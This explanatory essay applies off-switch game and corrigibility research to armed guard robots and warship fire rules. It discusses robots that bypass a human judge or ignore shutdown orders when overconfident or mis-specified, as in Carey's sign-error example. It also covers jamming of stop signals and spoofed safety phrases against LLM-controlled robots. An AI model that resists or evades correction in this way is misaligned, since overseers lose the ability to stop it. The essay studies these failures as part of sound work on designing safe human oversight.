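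If the person who can switch the robot off judges perfectly, waiting for her decision can't make things worse, because she will allow the action if it is good and prevent it if it is bad. This holds even if the robot is already fairly confident, because free information never makes a decision worse on average.

In the original game, the robot is unsure what the person wants. A guard robot is more often unsure about the situation, but the arithmetic is the same if the operator can find out the facts. Suppose a man has an 80 per cent chance of being an attacker and a 20 per cent chance of being harmless. Force is worth +10 against an attacker and −30 against a harmless man, and holding back is worth 0. These numbers are invented.

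| Robot's choice | If he is an attacker | If he is harmless | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use force at once | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask a judge who errs with probability *e* | 10 × (1 − *e*) | −30 × *e* | 8 − 14*e* |

Acting alone has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, which is 2. Asking a perfect judge removes the loss of 6 from shooting harmless people, which raises the expected value to 8. Asking is therefore better as long as the delay reduces that value by less than 6.

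The judge doesn't have to be very accurate. If he errs with probability *e* in either direction, asking beats acting alone when 8 − 14*e* is greater than 2, or when *e* is below 6/14 (about 0.43). Someone who is wrong four times in ten would still improve the result slightly, because shooting a harmless man is three times as bad as missing an attacker. But the less accurate the judge is, the less delay is acceptable. If he errs 10 per cent of the time, the penalty for delay must be below 4.6.

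### When asking stops paying

A robot that is certain of its purpose and its facts gains nothing from asking. If it puts the chance of an attack at 100 per cent, it values force at 10 and asking a judge who errs 5 per cent of the time at 9.5. It then has a reason to bypass the judge, although the true values may be 2 for force and 7.3 for asking. The watchbirds, which treated repair as murder, were an extreme case of such certainty.

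Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for this when the robot's belief about the value of an action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from asking = σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*

Here *S* measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the true value of the action, and *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot is certain, σ² is zero and only the loss from being overruled remains. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a robot facing an error-prone person keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

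A robot can be right to overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is useless. A guard robot needs accurate uncertainty, so that about 80 of every 100 people it rates as 80 per cent likely to be hostile really are.

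The operator also has to know something that the robot doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the game in which the person and the machine may each see only part of the situation. It proves that if the person has no relevant information beyond the machine's, the machine can do as well as possible without ever asking. An operator whose screen shows only "hostile, 80 per cent" can only repeat the robot's calculation, so he approves every shot. Asking him is worth 2, the same as acting alone, minus whatever is lost through the delay. The formula 8 − 14*e* doesn't apply to him, because his only errors are approving shots at harmless people. Human approval failed on the two warships partly because the people approving the shots relied on the same false beliefs as everyone else.

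Garber and colleagues also proved that if the machine can send the person everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision. Their model assumes that she is perfectly rational and that asking her has no drawbacks, but the result suggests that an operator's screen should show the video, the orders the robot gave and how the robot itself moved.

One of their examples shows that a machine needn't ask about everything. An assistant has to delete files on a computer but doesn't know which operating system it runs. On the wrong system, old code just fails, but new code can crash the computer. Always asking is worth 1 on average, while running old code at once and asking only about new code is worth 1.75. Similarly, a guard robot could switch on a floodlight without permission but ask before it shoots.

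Asking also takes time. If each second of delay adds a loss of 0.5 in the guard example, the robot can wait up to 12 seconds for a judge who is always right, or about nine for one who is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A rocket that arrives in less than a second may leave no time to ask.

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave examine the drawbacks of asking questions and what happens when a robot makes many decisions instead of one. If the person can only say "go ahead" or "switch off", a robot that has other useful things to do may ignore an order to switch off. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this problem in their model. The operator of a guard robot needs the same option, because he may want to stop one shot without leaving the gate unguarded all night.

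### Carey's objection

The off-switch result also assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes a disastrous action look excellent to the robot. The action is disastrous half the time, so the error causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of games. That is an average loss of 2.5 per game, while the most a person can win is 2.

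Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would give up a large gain. A guard robot that had lost the minus sign in −30 would make the same mistake. It would value immediate force at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30, or 14, and treat any veto as accidental.

Carey gets a better result by hard-coding the robot to shut down when told to, which lets the person win 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the places where the button works. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either, because a robot with no fault would also shut down.

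Gleave replies that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. This is true, but some methods are harder to get wrong. Engineers can test a lock on a trigger much more thoroughly than a robot's full set of beliefs about human values. A shutdown button is also meant for cases where the other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on them.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate among researchers over whether it is "a feature" or "a bug" for a machine to ignore a mistaken order to shut down. It may be a feature for the car with the toddler, but it seems much more likely to be a bug for an armed robot, because the robot's confidence may come from the same error the operator is trying to correct.

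*Human Control* (2023), which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt, sets out conditions under which a machine of this kind is guaranteed to shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the machine knows what the person has observed and that the person doesn't request shutdown needlessly. An operator with a second camera that the robot can't access would break the first condition, even though that camera is what makes his judgement valuable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking deference to people strictly above the task, so that no gain from the task can outweigh it. A guard robot built this way would accept a veto even when it calculated that an attacker would get through.

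### What each design costs in missed attackers

Some practical designs don't require the robot to reason about its own uncertainty. To compare them, suppose the robot rates each of 100 people as 80 per cent likely to be hostile, and that this rating is accurate. If the robot fires on all of them, it stops 80 attackers and shoots 20 harmless people. With the values used above, a design is worth having if it lets through fewer than three extra attackers for each harmless person it spares.

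| Design | Invented assumptions | Harmless people shot | Attackers missed | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on everyone | None | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Challenge by sound, light and gesture | Half the harmless people comply, and 1 in 10 attackers pretends to | 10 | 8 | 420 |
| Milder force only | It stops three in four attackers, and each harmless person hit costs 3 | 0 | 20 | 540 |
| Always retreat | Nobody else stops the attackers | 0 | 80 | 0 |
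| Stop order, with a lost signal counting as "stop" | The operator prevents half the wrong shots, and 1 in 4 attackers jams the signal | 10 | 20 | 300 |
| Ask first | The operator errs 10 per cent of the time | 2 | 8 | 660 |

The ranking depends on the assumptions, for which there is little evidence.

Better challenges have the most encouraging record. In Iraq, checkpoint deaths fell after the Army introduced lasers and more training, though other things changed too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a Ukrainian robot that broadcast "Surrender or die", after which 17 Russians came out with their hands up. This seems to be the attack near Kharkiv after which drones reportedly escorted two prisoners, so the figure of 17 is doubtful. A flying drone and a rocket had just hit the Russians' position, which probably made the message more persuasive. The Lowy Institute reports a Ukrainian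 minister's claim that in a single winter more than 100 Russians surrendered thanks to unmanned systems, but there is no matching count of people who tried to surrender and failed.

An owner can also teach people a signal before they meet the robot, as Ukraine did in 2022 with a video showing Russian soldiers how to surrender to drones. Attackers can learn the signal too, so a robot that accepts raised hands should keep the person at a distance until someone has checked them.

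### Milder force and retreat

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Nathan Wood used Arkin's reasoning to argue against autonomous weapons that kill, though he has since defended them. He granted that a robot can take risks, aim precisely and "simply get closer" when it is unsure. He argued that such a robot has little need to kill, and that the law of war forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. He did not object to autonomous robots that use non-lethal force.

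This philosophical argument has no field data behind it. The nearest experimental evidence is McClurg's simulation, in which robots with smoke reduced the number of victims but didn't stop the gunman. In the invented example, milder force would be better than firing on everyone even if it missed up to 53 of the 80 attackers. An owner with people asleep behind the robot would weigh a missed attacker very differently.

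Owners are also tempted to use milder force more often. With the table's figures, it is worth using whenever the chance of hostility is above about 29 per cent, so the robot would use it on many people who were probably harmless. The police who used a Taser on a man in a diabetic coma might have hesitated longer if they had only had guns.

Retreating avoids this problem and doesn't frighten people the way an approaching robot can. It also gives an operator more time to look at the person. If the robot backs away at one metre a second, a man who starts 70 metres away and follows at an ordinary walking pace needs 175 seconds to reach it instead of 50. Moving back may also give a robot something safe to do when its wait for help exceeds its safety margin, a problem described in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics.

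The robot must retreat 175 metres to gain those two minutes. That may be acceptable in a large car park, but not in front of a bedroom door, and a fixed gun can't retreat. If the robot keeps retreating and nobody else intervenes, it stops none of the 80 attackers. In the example, this is worse than firing on everyone, but only because 80 per cent of the people are hostile. If half were hostile, firing would be worth −1,000 and retreating would still be worth 0. Retreat is therefore a sensible default for a robot at a shopping centre, but not for a gun facing an invasion.

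### A stop order that always works

Arkin recommends that people be able to override an autonomous weapon while it is running. On a humanoid robot, this takes more than a button that cuts the power. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid that loses power in an emergency may fall on someone. It has to reach a stable posture first, and in the middle of some movements it can't. A guard robot can avoid much of this difficulty if the stop order locks the weapon at once and gives the robot more time to stop moving.

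The stop order also has to reach the robot. RAND notes that an enemy can jam a radio link but not a fibre-optic cable, though the cable limits the robot's range and a blast can cut it. A stop order therefore works reliably only if the weapon also locks when the link breaks. The weapon would unlock only while it kept receiving permission. An attacker with a jammer can then disarm the robot, which accounts for the 20 missed attackers in the table. Weapons that switch to autonomous operation when the link breaks avoid this problem.

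Attackers might also give the stop order themselves. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes attacks that halt robots run by language models using only legitimate safety phrases, played through a nearby speaker or sent over a compromised network. An intruder could try this at a gate. If the robot obeyed only its operator, however, a neighbour who shouted that the man was deaf would be as powerless as the neighbours in Oklahoma City. As a compromise, a bystander's warning could lock the weapon for a few seconds and alert the operator, who could then unlock it. An attacker would gain those few seconds, and could gain more by shouting again unless the operator could overrule him.

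### When the identification equipment fails

The failures on USS *Gettysburg* suggest that a ship needs a different rule for firing when its own identification equipment is broken. Suppose, using the invented error rates for that ship, that 20 of every 100 approaching objects are missiles. When the equipment works, a missing reply raises the chance of a missile to about 83 per cent. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold for firing is 75 per cent, so the ship should fire. When the receiver is dead, the chance stays at 20 per cent, and the ship should hold fire unless it has other evidence. A crew that kept using the normal rule would shoot at all 80 friendly aircraft.

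Industrial robots already follow a rule of this kind. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot that stands still if it loses communication and, after any stop, can't move again until a person resets it. A ship or a sentry gun could regularly query a friendly transponder nearby and switch to a stricter rule if it got no answer. This check would catch a dead receiver like the one in the example, but not a fault in a single aircraft, such as the one that led to the Tornado being shot down in 2003. The stricter rule would have to accept other signs of a friend, such as a radio call or flight along a published return route.

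*Physical AI* warns that a robot must check its saved plans against fresh observations before reusing them. A guard robot that restarts with the man at the gate still labeled "hostile" would repeat its earlier mistake without the evidence that led to it.

Holding fire during a fault could let through all 20 missiles in the example if the crew had no other way to recognise them. The US Air Force accepted a similar risk in 2003 when it took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, and no more ballistic missiles came. More missiles may come at a ship under attack, so a stricter rule needs a second way to identify targets that doesn't depend on the broken equipment.
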